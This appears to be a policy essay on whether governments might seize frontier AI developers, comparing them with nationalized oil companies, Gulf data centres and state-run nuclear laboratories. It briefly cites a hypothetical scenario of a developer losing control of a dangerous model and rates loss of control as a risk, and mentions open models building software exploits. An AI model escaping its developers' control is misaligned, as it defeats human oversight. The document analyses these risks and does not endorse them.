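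Control through regulation can also harm the state, because it can frighten investors almost as much as seizure does. Investors cannot tell in advance where it will stop. After regulators in China stopped the payments company Ant Group from listing on the stock market in 2020 and then punished several other technology companies, Chinese technology shares lost more than $1 trillion in value, and the country's start-ups found it harder to raise foreign money.

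American developers have protections that Chinese ones lack. Lin's ruling removed some of the pressure on Anthropic, and a Chinese court is unlikely to do the same for ByteDance. But courts block informal pressure more readily than they block a law passed by Congress that pays the owners. If American judges kept striking down orders like Hegseth's, a government determined to control a developer might therefore have more reason to ask Congress for ownership.

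Beijing still takes over private companies, but the best-known recent cases are in finance. In 2018 regulators seized Anbang, a private insurer that had borrowed heavily to buy foreign hotels and companies, and an industry rescue fund put about 60 billion yuan into it. Regulators could have used licences and board seats to stop Anbang from selling policies, but not to pay its customers. Washington or Beijing would face the same problem with an AI developer that could no longer afford its compute, because regulation alone cannot keep a bankrupt company running.

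## How well does the comparison with oil fit AI?

Most of the evidence about when states seize companies comes from oil fields and mines. An AI developer in its home state differs from an oil concession in most of the ways that mattered for seizure, though a foreign-owned data centre is much more like one.

| | Oil concession around 1970 | Frontier AI developer in its home state | Foreign-owned data centre in a host state |
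|---|---|---|---|
| Can the owner move it? | No | Technically yes, since weights are files, but the state can forbid it | No |
| Does it lose value if left alone? | Hardly | Yes, within months | Yes, within a few years |
| Does it make large profits now? | Yes, above all when prices jump | Little or none | Rent, as long as customers stay |
| Does the public think it owns the resource? | Usually, and often the law agrees | Some politicians argue for a share | Only the land and the electricity |
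| Is the owner foreign? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who knows how to run it? | The company, and later local staff too | The staff and, increasingly, the models | Local engineers, using foreign chips and software |

### How long a seized model keeps its value

Iran seized its oil industry in 1951, and the oil was still in the ground when a new consortium arrived three years later. An AI model loses most of its commercial value in far less time. Customers have little reason to pay extra for a model once anyone can download an equally good one for free, so the lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long a seized model would stay valuable.

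To estimate this lag, Raschka counted the days from when a closed model on public sale first reached a given score to when each major open-weight model with the same score came out. Several leading open models were two to six months behind at launch. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on 4 November. By early December the gap had grown to about three months, because no better open model had appeared.

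Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, judged by the length of the tasks models can finish. The lag is longer for hacking, the ability that worries governments most. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found recent open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI's index of hacking ability showed a lag of six to seven months in October.

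If a government seized a developer and let its research stop, the public could get an equally good model for free within about half a year. It might take a little longer, since developers usually have stronger models than the ones they sell, and the government would seize those too.

Without further research, a seized AI model would lose value much faster than an oil field. If the model at first earned $1 billion a month after running costs, and that income halved every four months, it would earn about $6 billion in total. An oil field that began with the same monthly income and declined by 5 per cent a year would earn about $234 billion, though much of it decades later. To keep up the income from AI, the state would have to continue the research, which takes researchers, new chips and a great deal of cash.

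A government that seized a developer to keep a dangerous ability out of other hands would also gain only a few months. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a British and American test in July of Kimi K3, then a new Chinese open-weight model. In each of 41 tasks, a model had to exploit a known flaw in software that web browsers use. The best closed models gained full control of the software in about twenty tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. By November another Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.3, had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

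A model loses value because rivals keep building better ones. If the US government took over every American developer and halted their work, no American company would overtake the seized models, but Chinese developers still would. The best open model is already Chinese. This is one reason people who want a halt in AI development usually want an international one.

Vernon's obsolescing bargain, in which a company loses bargaining power once it has sunk its money, also fits AI less well. A mining company digs its shafts once, but a frontier developer has to build a new model every few months, so the state always needs something the company has not yet made.

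### How much profit there is to seize

Governments tended to seize oil companies and mines when profits were high. AI developers have enormous revenue but little profit. Anthropic, for example, had a small operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* says most commercial frontier developers carry more debt, relative to their income, than almost any other industry would tolerate. Much of the money they take in goes to cloud companies and chipmakers such as Nvidia.

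In Opp's model, the state can seize a whole year's output because the company has already paid to produce it. That is roughly true of an oil field whose wells and pipelines are in place. Anthropic rents most of its computers, so its revenue would stop soon after the rent payments stopped, unless the state also seized the data centres.

Low profits do not protect a developer from expropriation, because the government would lose little tax revenue by seizing it. The developer also has no spare profit to offer a government that wants a larger share, as Saudi Arabia did in 1950.

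Investors value Anthropic at about $1.6 trillion because they expect huge profits later, but those profits may never come. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a widespread worry that cheap open models will turn AI models into an ordinary commodity and destroy the leading developers' margins. Mozilla lists one open model that scored two points below Anthropic's Fable 5 on a general index at 30 per cent of the price. If customers switch to such models, there will be little profit to seize in future either. If one developer instead pulls far ahead, its profits will grow, and so will the temptation to seize them.

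For now, a government has a much better reason to seize an AI developer for control than for money. The oil statistics are little help in estimating how likely a seizure for control is, because price jumps have much less to do with it.

### Who owns the resource

Mexico could tell the oil companies that the oil underground already belonged to the nation, and the UN General Assembly later supported such claims. No comparable law makes AI models, which companies made with private money, public property.

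The text used to train AI models is a better basis for a public claim. Grogan calls it a shared commons that no developer owns. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has told governments to treat their countries' data as a natural resource and not to export it for others to refine and sell back. Iranians likewise complained that the British company refined their oil and sold it to them at high prices.

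An oil field lies under one country, but the text that trained Claude or ChatGPT came from people all over the world, and much of it belongs to individual writers and publishers. That is a better argument for paying those owners than for ownership by the US government. Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have both argued that Americans should get a share of AI companies, which suggests that the public can come to feel entitled to one without any legal basis.

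The leading American developers are also not foreign-owned, and foreign ownership did most to unite the public against oil companies. Cárdenas and Mossadegh could present a seizure as a defence of the nation, but a president who seized OpenAI would be taking it from Americans, who vote and can sue.

### Could automation replace the staff?

Know-how has protected some companies even where the law did not. Bolivia's 2006 gas nationalization stopped short of the full expropriation the government had announced, which Opp attributes to a lack of local expertise. An AI developer's researchers protect it in a similar way through their expertise, but that protection may weaken as AI models take over more of the research.

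OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), OpenAI's second report, published in November, found that AI agents completed without human help 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team for three months' access to frontier agents.

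These reports do not discuss nationalization, so the link to seizure is an inference. A state that took over OpenAI would acquire the agents along with the weights, and unlike staff, the agents could not resign. The more research they do, the fewer people the state must persuade to stay. In the earlier example of Opp's model with a patient government, the company is safe only while the state could earn less than about 58 per cent of the company's profit by itself. If automation raised what the state could earn from 25 to 60 per cent of that profit, the company would lose its protection without any change in the law.

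Automation also makes compute more important. OpenAI expects compute to limit progress more as other bottlenecks ease. The US government could commandeer data centres much more easily than it could recruit the best researchers, so this shift would also favour the state.

The figures do not yet show that a state could run a developer without its staff. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and agents do very little of the high-level planning. Between early 2026 and July, people had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed in 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Part of the improvement since March may come from researchers delegating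 more suitable tasks.

OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. If so, its technical lead might come to depend on a much smaller group of people who direct AI agents. A state might find it easier to win over fifty people than several thousand, but losing ten of the fifty would do far more harm.

Faster research would also shorten the useful life of whatever the state seized. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as in the past on clearly defined tasks, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. If a government needed six months to learn how to direct the agents, its rivals could by then have made nearly a year's progress at the earlier pace.

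Officials would struggle to know when AI agents could replace a developer's staff. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. A government could seize a developer because it overestimated what the agents could do, as some governments overestimated how easily they could run an oil industry.

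### Data centres in the Gulf

A data centre in a foreign country resembles an oil concession in that it costs billions, cannot move, and depends on the host state for land and electricity. Its owner therefore faces Vernon's obsolescing bargain once the centre is built.

Microsoft and Amazon both run data centres in the Gulf, and Microsoft has said it will invest about $15 billion in the United Arab Emirates between 2023 and 2029. For OpenAI's Stargate project there, by contrast, the Emirati company G42 is building the site, and OpenAI and the American software company Oracle are to run it. A host state has less to seize when a local company already owns the building.

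Suppose a Gulf government seized an American data centre with 100,000 chips. If all the chips were rented out all year at $2 an hour each, they would bring in about $1.75 billion. Foreign customers would probably leave, but the government could use the chips itself.

A host state that seized an American company's chips would have trouble getting the best models to run on them. The company could delete its model weights remotely, or withhold the keys if the weights were encrypted, before officials learned to operate the machines. The host would then run open-weight models, which are only a few months behind and might be good enough for its ministries and schools. Chips can easily switch between models. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August, other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing capacity in the following week.

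Losing the software would be more of a nuisance. Yew and colleagues note that the commercial version of Nvidia's model-building toolkit requires a licence, which starts at $4,500 per chip a year. Licences for 100,000 chips would cost at least $450 million a year, and Washington could forbid Nvidia to sell them. Much of the software is free to download, though, so local engineers could keep running it without updates or support.

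The host would suffer most from losing its supply of new chips. The amount of computing capacity added worldwide has been doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If total capacity grows at that rate, a seized stock of chips would have 40 per cent of its original share of the world's compute after one year, 16 per cent after two and 6 per cent after three. Chips also fail, and the host could not easily buy replacements. China might sell it some, but only about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to China since 2022, compared with 72 per cent to the United States.

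This threat partly replaces the military protection that oil companies lost around 1970, because Washington can punish a seizure by refusing export licences, with little harm to itself. Companies can protect themselves further by installing chips in stages, much as Imperial Oil planned to develop Cold Lake. Stargate UAE, for example, is to start with 200 megawatts of a planned gigawatt.

A host is therefore more likely to press for a larger share than to seize the site. It could raise electricity prices or demand that the owner reserve some chips for local users, which is closer to creeping expropriation. Seizure becomes more likely if the United States has already cut off the supply for some other reason, because the host then has little left to lose, like Sri Lanka after it lost American aid in 1963.

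### Sovereign AI and sovereign oil

Many governments want "sovereign AI", meaning AI systems under their own control, and American companies now sell it to them. Yew and colleagues compare these sales with the way foreign companies ran Middle Eastern oil before nationalization. They draw on marketing and policy material from Nvidia, the large cloud companies and model developers, and on histories of Aramco and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company.

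Yew and colleagues found similar language in the oil and AI industries. Aramco, while still an American company, presented itself as Saudi Arabia's partner in building a modern nation and hired historians to tell that story. Nvidia also speaks of partnership and promises countries that they will become AI leaders. The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company calculated Iran's royalties with complicated formulas, which kept negotiations focused on the arithmetic rather than on who controlled the oil. Yew and colleagues think encryption and rules on where data is stored can also draw attention away from control today, because an American cloud company may still run the service and may still have to hand over data to the US government.

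They point out two limits to their comparison. Oil companies came to a country to get a resource, while AI companies say they are bringing one. Oil also exists only in certain places, whereas companies claim that any country can produce AI. Yew and colleagues reply that AI companies still extract resources, including land, electricity, data and cheap labour. One American company paid people $21.55 an hour to label data in German and $1.43 an hour for the same kind of work in Telugu, an Indian language.

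The most useful lesson for host states in Yew and colleagues' argument is that oil-producing countries still depended on foreign expertise after nationalization gave them legal ownership. Local staff had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machines, and foreign companies had kept engineering and research elsewhere. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India, and if they learn only Nvidia's tools, India could become dependent in the same way. Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much skill a supplier passes on. Since coming under Saudi ownership, Aramco has scored its own suppliers on this kind of measure.

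The paper shows similarities in how companies talk and structure their contracts. It does not test whether countries that bought sovereign AI have become more dependent than those that did not. But there is already some evidence that suppliers keep the power to cut customers off. Microsoft ended an Israeli military unit's access to some of its cloud services in 2025, and Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to two models in June 2026.

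*Sovereign by necessity?* reaches a compatible conclusion without drawing on the history of oil. Most states can control which models they run, on whose data and under what rules, but they cannot train frontier models because the cost rises by a factor of two to three and a half each year and two countries control about 90 per cent of the compute. The paper recommends that these states negotiate guarantees of access, keep open-weight models in reserve and pool computing power with their neighbours.

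## Who runs a company after a seizure, and does it keep working?

A state that owns an oil industry still needs people who can run it. Iran's output almost stopped after the British staff left Abadan in 1951. Saudi Arabia and Venezuela avoided this in the 1970s by keeping the existing managers. Saudi Arabia later replaced its foreign managers slowly, while Venezuela dismissed nearly half of its oil workers in 2003.

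### Saudi Arabia kept the managers

In 1970 four American companies owned the Arabian American Oil Company (Aramco). It had almost 11,000 workers, and its planners thought 6,000 would be enough by 1980, according to *Energy to the World* (McMurray 2024), a history that Aramco published. Then demand for oil jumped, and Aramco's output rose from 3.5 million barrels a day in 1970 to 8.2 million in 1974. Its workforce doubled to about 20,000 between 1971 and 1976.

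Ahmed Zaki Yamani, the Saudi oil minister, wanted the state to buy into Aramco instead of seizing it, so that the state could learn the business while the American owners went on trading the oil. The first agreement gave Saudi Arabia 25 per cent from January 1973 and set a target of 51 per cent by 1982. The price of oil then nearly quadrupled within months, and the government moved faster. It raised its stake to 60 per cent in 1974, according to the official history on Aramco's website. In 1980 it bought the rest, with financial effect from 1976.

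Saudi Arabia could give Aramco orders before it owned most of the company. In October 1973, when it held a quarter of the shares, it told Aramco to stop supplying the United States because of American support for Israel. Frank Jungers, Aramco's American chief executive, obeyed and tracked where every exported barrel went. He thought the government would nationalize the company at once if he refused. Senator Henry Jackson called Aramco's compliance "a flagrant case of corporate disloyalty".

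Meanwhile, Aramco was hiring more foreigners. Saudis fell from 82 per cent of its staff in 1971 to 74 per cent in 1976 because the company could not train them fast enough. After the 1980 purchase, the government kept the old Aramco on as manager, with an American, John Kelberer, as chairman and chief executive. Ali Al-Naimi became the first Saudi president in 1984 and chief executive in 1988, fifteen years after the state bought its first shares. A new state company, Saudi Aramco, took over that year, and the government said the change would not affect current operations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis Will Form State Oil Firm to Reduce U.S. Role*.

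Aramco used those years to train replacements. The number of trainees in its industrial training centres rose from 1,000 in 1970 to 5,500 in 1975. A programme for young professionals started with 400 people in 1980 and peaked at 910 in 1987, according to Saudi Aramco's *1980s*. In 1983 the company opened a centre in Dhahran for exploration and engineering work that its former owners had done in America and Europe.

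McMurray calls this the smoothest transition to national ownership the world had seen. A company history is likely to be favorable, but the record mostly supports the claim. Saudi output fell from about 10 million barrels a day in 1980 to about 3.5 million in 1985 because the government cut production to hold up the price. Output was back above 8 million by the early 1990s.

In *Four decades that changed a company and a country*, the historian Ellen Wald (2018) argues that Aramco did better under Saudi ownership. She puts its 2018 value at 500 to 1,000 times its estimated 1972 value of $2 billion. Part of that increase came from the price of oil, which had risen roughly thirtyfold. Her stronger argument is that the American owners wanted Aramco only to supply them with crude oil and had no reason to let it compete with their own refineries. Under Saudi ownership it built a refining business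 in the United States and Asia.

### Venezuela kept the managers, then dismissed them

Venezuela took over its oil industry on 1 January 1976 and put it under a new holding company, Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA). The operating companies changed little. Exxon's subsidiary became Lagoven and Shell's became Maraven, with much the same staff, most of whom were already Venezuelan. The former owners sold technical help under contract. PDVSA gained a reputation as one of the best-run state oil companies.

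The company's managers also became powerful. They preferred to invest in new fields and foreign refineries, while politicians wanted more money for the treasury. *Does Ownership Matter?* (Wolf, 2008) cites a bleak view of such conflicts, in which either the company captures the state or the state stops the company from working properly.

Hugo Chávez, who became president in 1999, wanted PDVSA to fund social programmes and respect OPEC's limits on output. In April 2002 he dismissed several of its executives on live television, and days later a coup removed him for two days. That December most of PDVSA's managers and many of its workers joined a national strike to force him out. The government restarted the fields with soldiers, retired staff and loyal workers. It then dismissed about 18,000 PDVSA employees.

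| Date | Barrels a day | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.7 million | Foreign companies still owned the industry |
| 1998 | 3.1 million | PDVSA's own managers had run it for 22 years |
| January 2003 | Under 1 million | Strike |
| July 2018 | 1.3 million | Mass dismissals, new seizures, a fall in the oil price |
| 2025 | 0.94 million | Six years of US oil sanctions |
| October 2026 | 1.22 million | US forces had captured President Maduro, and foreign companies were returning |

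The 1970 and 2025 figures come from Industrial Info Resources, and those for 1998 and October 2026 from La Verdad's *La producción petrolera nacional mantiene el crecimiento y sube un 1,49 %* (2026).

PDVSA kept working for years after the dismissals. Output was back to about 2.5 million barrels a day within months and stayed above 2 million for more than a decade, though much of that came from projects that foreign companies had built in the 1990s. But PDVSA had lost many of its experienced engineers. Some went to Colombia, where they helped double oil output between 2005 and 2013.

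The government also gave PDVSA new tasks, such as distributing food and building houses, and by the early 2010s the payroll had passed 100,000. After the 2007 seizures, PDVSA had to run projects that Exxon and ConocoPhillips had built. When the oil price fell in 2014, the company had little money for repairs. Argus Media attributed the steep fall in output to shrinking revenue, cuts in maintenance and investment, blackouts and a shortage of workers.

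PDVSA's output had already fallen by more than half from its 1998 level when the United States sanctioned its oil sales in January 2019. Venezuelan officials blame American sanctions for the decline, and limits on borrowing had made things worse since 2017. The oil sanctions then helped push output to about half a million barrels a day in 2020. The exact share of the decline caused by the dismissals is unknown. State ownership alone is a poor explanation, because the state also owned PDVSA in its good years.

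Venezuela reversed course in 2026, after US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January. The interim government under Delcy Rodríguez rewrote the oil law to attract foreign investors. *Venezuela Says It Has Signed 84 Oil Deals* (Silva Santos, 2026) reports that PDVSA had signed 84 new oil and gas deals by November. ExxonMobil agreed to return, 19 years after it left. In August Rodríguez and President Trump announced that a company 35 per cent owned by the Pentagon would develop a fifth of the country's reserves. After nine months of growth, output was still less than half of what PDVSA produced in 1998.

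### Are state oil companies less efficient?

Wolf's comparison of the world's 50 largest oil and gas companies between 1987 and 2006 gives broader evidence of what state ownership usually does than two countries can. It allowed for differences in size, business mix and the oil price. State companies outside OPEC employed 23 to 71 per cent more people than private ones for the same assets, and got 7 to 18 per cent less output from those assets. Their return on assets was roughly 8 to 9 per cent, against 10 to 11 per cent for private companies.

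State companies in OPEC countries were an exception to this pattern, getting about 70 per cent more output from their assets than private companies did. Wolf thinks the most likely reason is geology, because a company with huge, shallow fields needs fewer people and less equipment per barrel. The asset data left out Saudi Aramco, which publishes less than private companies do.

*Privatising national oil companies* (Wolf and Pollitt, 2008) followed 28 state oil companies before and after they first sold shares to the public, which avoids comparing companies with different geology. In the seven years around the first sale, output rose by 40 per cent, and the number of workers relative to the size of the business fell by 35 per cent. Many of the gains came before the sale, while the state still owned everything. This suggests a government can improve a state company if it wants to, though governments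 that sell shares may also be the ones most willing to reform.

State companies can look wasteful because governments ask them to do more than make money. From 1997 to 2001 Mexico took 49 per cent of the revenue of its state oil company, Pemex, in tax. Other governments want jobs or cheap petrol. Hartley and Medlock (2013), in *Changes in the Operational Efficiency of National Oil Companies*, measured how much revenue 61 companies earned from the resources they used. On this measure a company that has to sell petrol cheaply looks inefficient, although drivers benefit. Hart Energy reports estimates from Rice University's Baker Institute that state companies are on average 60 to 65 per cent as efficient as the private majors, but only 35 per cent as efficient if they sell fuel at subsidized prices.

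Hartley and Medlock found that overstaffing and cheap fuel explained much of the gap but not all of it, and that the gap narrowed between 2001 and 2009. Wolf estimates that the lower return on assets cost a typical large state company $1.0 to 1.4 billion a year. A government that got more than that in jobs and cheap fuel might think it a fair bargain. *Efficiency or Fiscal Revenue?* (2004) makes a similar defence of state companies in the big exporters, concluding that private companies cannot match them in raising tax revenue there, even though the state companies operate with a great deal of slack.

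Some of the inefficiency at state companies brings no public benefit. Wolf cites a leaked audit that found Pertamina, Indonesia's state oil company, lost $6.1 billion over two years to corruption and inefficiency. Pertamina spent $5.50 to produce a barrel of oil when the industry average was $1.20.

A loss of efficiency that an oil company can survive could be fatal to a frontier AI developer. An oil company that wastes a fifth of its money still has its oil, but a seized AI developer that made only nine months' progress in a year would end the year three months behind where it would otherwise have been. In December 2026, the best free model was about three months behind the best closed models.

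### State ownership with private management

The United States uses a third arrangement for its nuclear weapons, in which the state owns the site and a private organisation runs it. The Manhattan Project began this arrangement because the army had few people who could build a new kind of chemical plant. DuPont ran the plutonium works at Hanford. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a subsidiary of the photography company Eastman Kodak ran one uranium plant and Union Carbide ran another. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bomb.

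The contractors employed the staff, while the government paid the costs and owned the results. General Electric took over Hanford from DuPont in 1946. AT&T, the telephone company, managed the Sandia weapons laboratory for 44 years without a fee. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone until 2006, and since 2018 has run it with Texas A&M University and the research organisation Battelle. Most of the staff keep their jobs when the contractor changes, so the government can replace poor managers without closing the laboratory. Sixteen of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories work this way today.

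Contractors can also pay more than the civil service, whose ordinary pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year. But an operator whose costs the government covers has little reason to save money, and officials still interfere. In 2004 Los Alamos stopped most of its work for weeks, and some of it for months, to look for two missing computer disks. Investigators concluded that the disks had never existed, and officials put the cost of the stoppage at up to $370 million.

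A government that seized a developer's weights and computers could hire the same company to keep running them. This arrangement would suit Google better than Anthropic. DuPont's engineers worked at Hanford knowing they could return to the company's large existing business, and Google's engineers would have the same option. Anthropic has no other business, so its shares would be worth little once the state owned its models. According to the Cairo Review, the United States is more likely to treat developers like arms manufacturers, which stay private but have staff with security clearances, secret projects and a duty to put the government first in a crisis.

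### Would an AI developer's staff stay?

OpenAI's staff have already shown that they can put pressure on whoever controls the company. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, with a mostly new board.

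The threat worked because Microsoft had offered jobs to all the staff and had the computers and legal rights to continue OpenAI's work. The staff also had money at stake, since they were about to sell some shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A government that seized OpenAI could warn Microsoft not to hire the staff, and would not need investors' approval.

Researchers have a reason to stay at a developer because they receive their shares over several years. At its late November 2026 share price, Anthropic had promised employees and others options and shares worth more than $400 billion, before subtracting what option holders must pay for their shares.

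A seizure would break this tie whether or not the state paid. If the state bought all the shares at the market price, many employees would become rich and could leave the next day. If it cancelled the shares employees had not yet received, they would lose their main reason to stay. The state could instead promise them cash on the dates the shares were due. If employees were due $200 billion over four years, that would cost $50 billion a year, about twice the yearly budget of the agency that runs the nuclear weapons laboratories.

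The American government normally gives security clearances only to citizens. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38 per cent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Some of the Chinese graduates have since become citizens, but checks take months and officials look closely at relatives abroad. The June 2026 order against Anthropic, which also covered its foreign employees, was a small example of restrictions based on nationality.

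The Manhattan Project made exceptions to its security restrictions for some foreign scientists. Enrico Fermi, who built the first reactor, was legally an enemy alien when he began working on the project. The project also admitted Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, who gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. A government running an AI developer would also have to choose between losing talent and risking spies, and it would have far more foreign-born staff.

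If the state seized only one developer, the others would immediately recruit its researchers. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million. If the state seized every American developer, researchers could still start companies abroad or join Google DeepMind's London office, unless Washington had taken that too. The Cairo Review similarly argues that a nationalized Chinese developer could fall behind if it lost its best researchers, even with privileged access to state computers.

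The US government could not simply order civilians to stay in their jobs, because the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, also forbids forced labour. It has come close in emergencies. During the Second World War, officials stopped employers from hiring workers away from essential industries without a release. In 1944 President Roosevelt sought a law that would have let him direct civilians to jobs, but Congress refused. In 1946 President Truman asked for power to draft strikers into the army. The House agreed the same day, but the strike ended and the Senate dropped the idea.

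The wartime rule on hiring is the most likely model, because it restricts the employer and leaves the worker free to quit. A ban on private frontier development would have the same effect without mentioning staff, since researchers who left could not do the same work anywhere else in the country. They could still leave the field, or stay and do as little as possible.

Researchers have resisted government work less successfully than they resisted OpenAI's board. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2026 OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but this did not stop OpenAI from working for the Pentagon. Almost everyone at OpenAI wanted Altman back, while AI researchers disagree about working for the military. A revolt could also backfire. The Cairo Review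 lists one among the events that might lead officials to use contracts, export controls or priority orders.

Some staff might welcome a takeover, especially those who joined to make AI safe and distrust commercial pressure. Employees' leverage will weaken if AI agents do more of the research.

### A national laboratory and a utility

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have made the most detailed recent proposal for running a nationalized developer, in an article published in The Guardian on 23 August 2026 and republished on Schneier on Security. Their proposal applies only if investors decide that OpenAI and Anthropic will never make enough money. It would split each company in two. Congress would oversee the research half, as it does the national laboratories. Local or regional bodies would own the computers and sell the public access to them at regulated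 prices.

Schneier and Sanders expect that the public agencies would not take advertisers' money, would train only on properly licensed data, and would not waste electricity on nearly identical training runs, as rival companies do. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories. Those laboratories build useful models but are not at the frontier.

The weakest part of the plan is pay. Schneier and Sanders want salaries in line with the civil service, and say that employees who dislike this can go elsewhere. But staff at nearly all the national laboratories work for contractors, not the civil service, which helps the laboratories recruit. The proposal includes the laboratories' name and public oversight but not this arrangement. The omission would matter less after a crash, when private developers might also be cutting pay, though Google could still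 use its advertising profits to hire the best people.

The utility comparison fits the part of the business that runs finished models, since customers buy a fairly standard service by the amount they use, as they do with electricity. But a power company can recover the cost of a plant from its customers over thirty years, while AI chips are outdated within a few. An AI utility would have to charge much more each year or be left with debts for old chips. It would also have to buy or rent the computers first, because Anthropic owns few of them.

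Splitting the companies would also cut research off from the customers who now help pay for it, so Congress would have to provide the money. Schneier and Sanders mention a federal research portfolio of $200 billion a year. Anthropic's spending commitments alone come to about four and a half times that, though spread over several years. Schneier and Sanders would spend far less because they reject the race to build AI that can replace people. On those terms, the plan makes sense as a way to rescue useful products from bankruptcy, but it would probably not keep the agencies level with private or Chinese competitors.

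Investors had not rejected either company by December 2026. If they did, Congress could improve the plan by copying the weapons laboratories more closely, with a contractor employing the researchers and a multi-year budget.

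## Would AI development be safer under state ownership?

State ownership could make AI development safer by removing the pressure to earn money from each new model. It could also make development more dangerous, because the government would be overseeing itself. The dangers include a model escaping its developers' control, theft of its weights, its use by outsiders to build weapons or break into computers, and misuse by the government that owns it.

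### The case for state ownership

A private developer earns money by releasing models and may lose customers if a rival releases a better one first. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a company finds that its new model has dangerous abilities and doubts that its safeguards are good enough. It uses the model for AI research anyway, because it fears that a less careful competitor will overtake it, and it eventually loses control.

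That scenario is invented, but some companies have openly allowed for such pressure. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that Anthropic's safety policy at the time let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at all intellectual tasks.) If the government ran the only American project, it could set one standard for when to stop, and no domestic rival could gain by ignoring it.

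This works only if the government takes over every American frontier developer or bans the others. Even then, Chinese developers would still be competing.

Supporters also expect a government to guard model weights better than a company would. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to keep determined foreign states from stealing weights. But governments lose secrets too. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, spread with the help of a hacking tool stolen from the NSA. The RAND finding supports government help with security, which a company could receive while staying private.

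An owner can also stop work that a regulator may have no power to stop. The export rules that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026 give the department no clear power over a training run in an American data centre with only American staff. If the government owned the developer, it could stop the run by instructing the managers.

### The case against it

A government that takes over an AI developer may well do so because it fears that another country will develop advanced AI first. The commercial race would then become a military one. The United States began the Manhattan Project because it feared a German bomb. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project. Almost everyone else stayed, and the government continued the work after Germany surrendered, although it had complete power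 to stop.

Some of the project's scientists objected to using the bomb on Japan. A government committee took advice from four physicists, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding.

Public agencies also face schedule pressure in peacetime. In January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters for the space shuttle *Challenger*, advised NASA not to launch in cold weather. NASA managers objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people on board.

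Barnett and Scher compare a US national project with a "light-touch" world like today's, in which private companies develop AI with little government control.

| Danger | US national project | Light-touch private development |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | High | High |
| Misuse by outsiders | Low | High |
| War | High | Medium |
| Lasting oppressive or harmful rule | High | Medium |

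These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, not measurements. Their reasoning still separates two claims that supporters of nationalization often combine. A single project can keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, but it doesn't make the models easier to control, and an arms race may leave less time to learn how to do so.

Secrecy would make mistakes harder to find. In December 1949 the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air to help develop ways of detecting Soviet plants. People living downwind did not find out until 1986. Outside researchers can now test any AI model that is on sale, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published what they found. If the government classified its models, only people with clearances could look for faults.

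The developer would also lose some of its safety staff, because some would refuse military work and others could not get a clearance. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI and continued the same kind of research there. Under a single national project, a safety researcher who lost a dispute with management would have no other American frontier developer to join, so management would have less reason to fear a resignation.

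### Do public plants break the rules more often?

The US government already regulates many publicly owned facilities, including its own. American cities run power plants, hospitals and waterworks under the same pollution and water-quality laws as private companies. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) uses these laws to test whether public owners behave differently from private ones.

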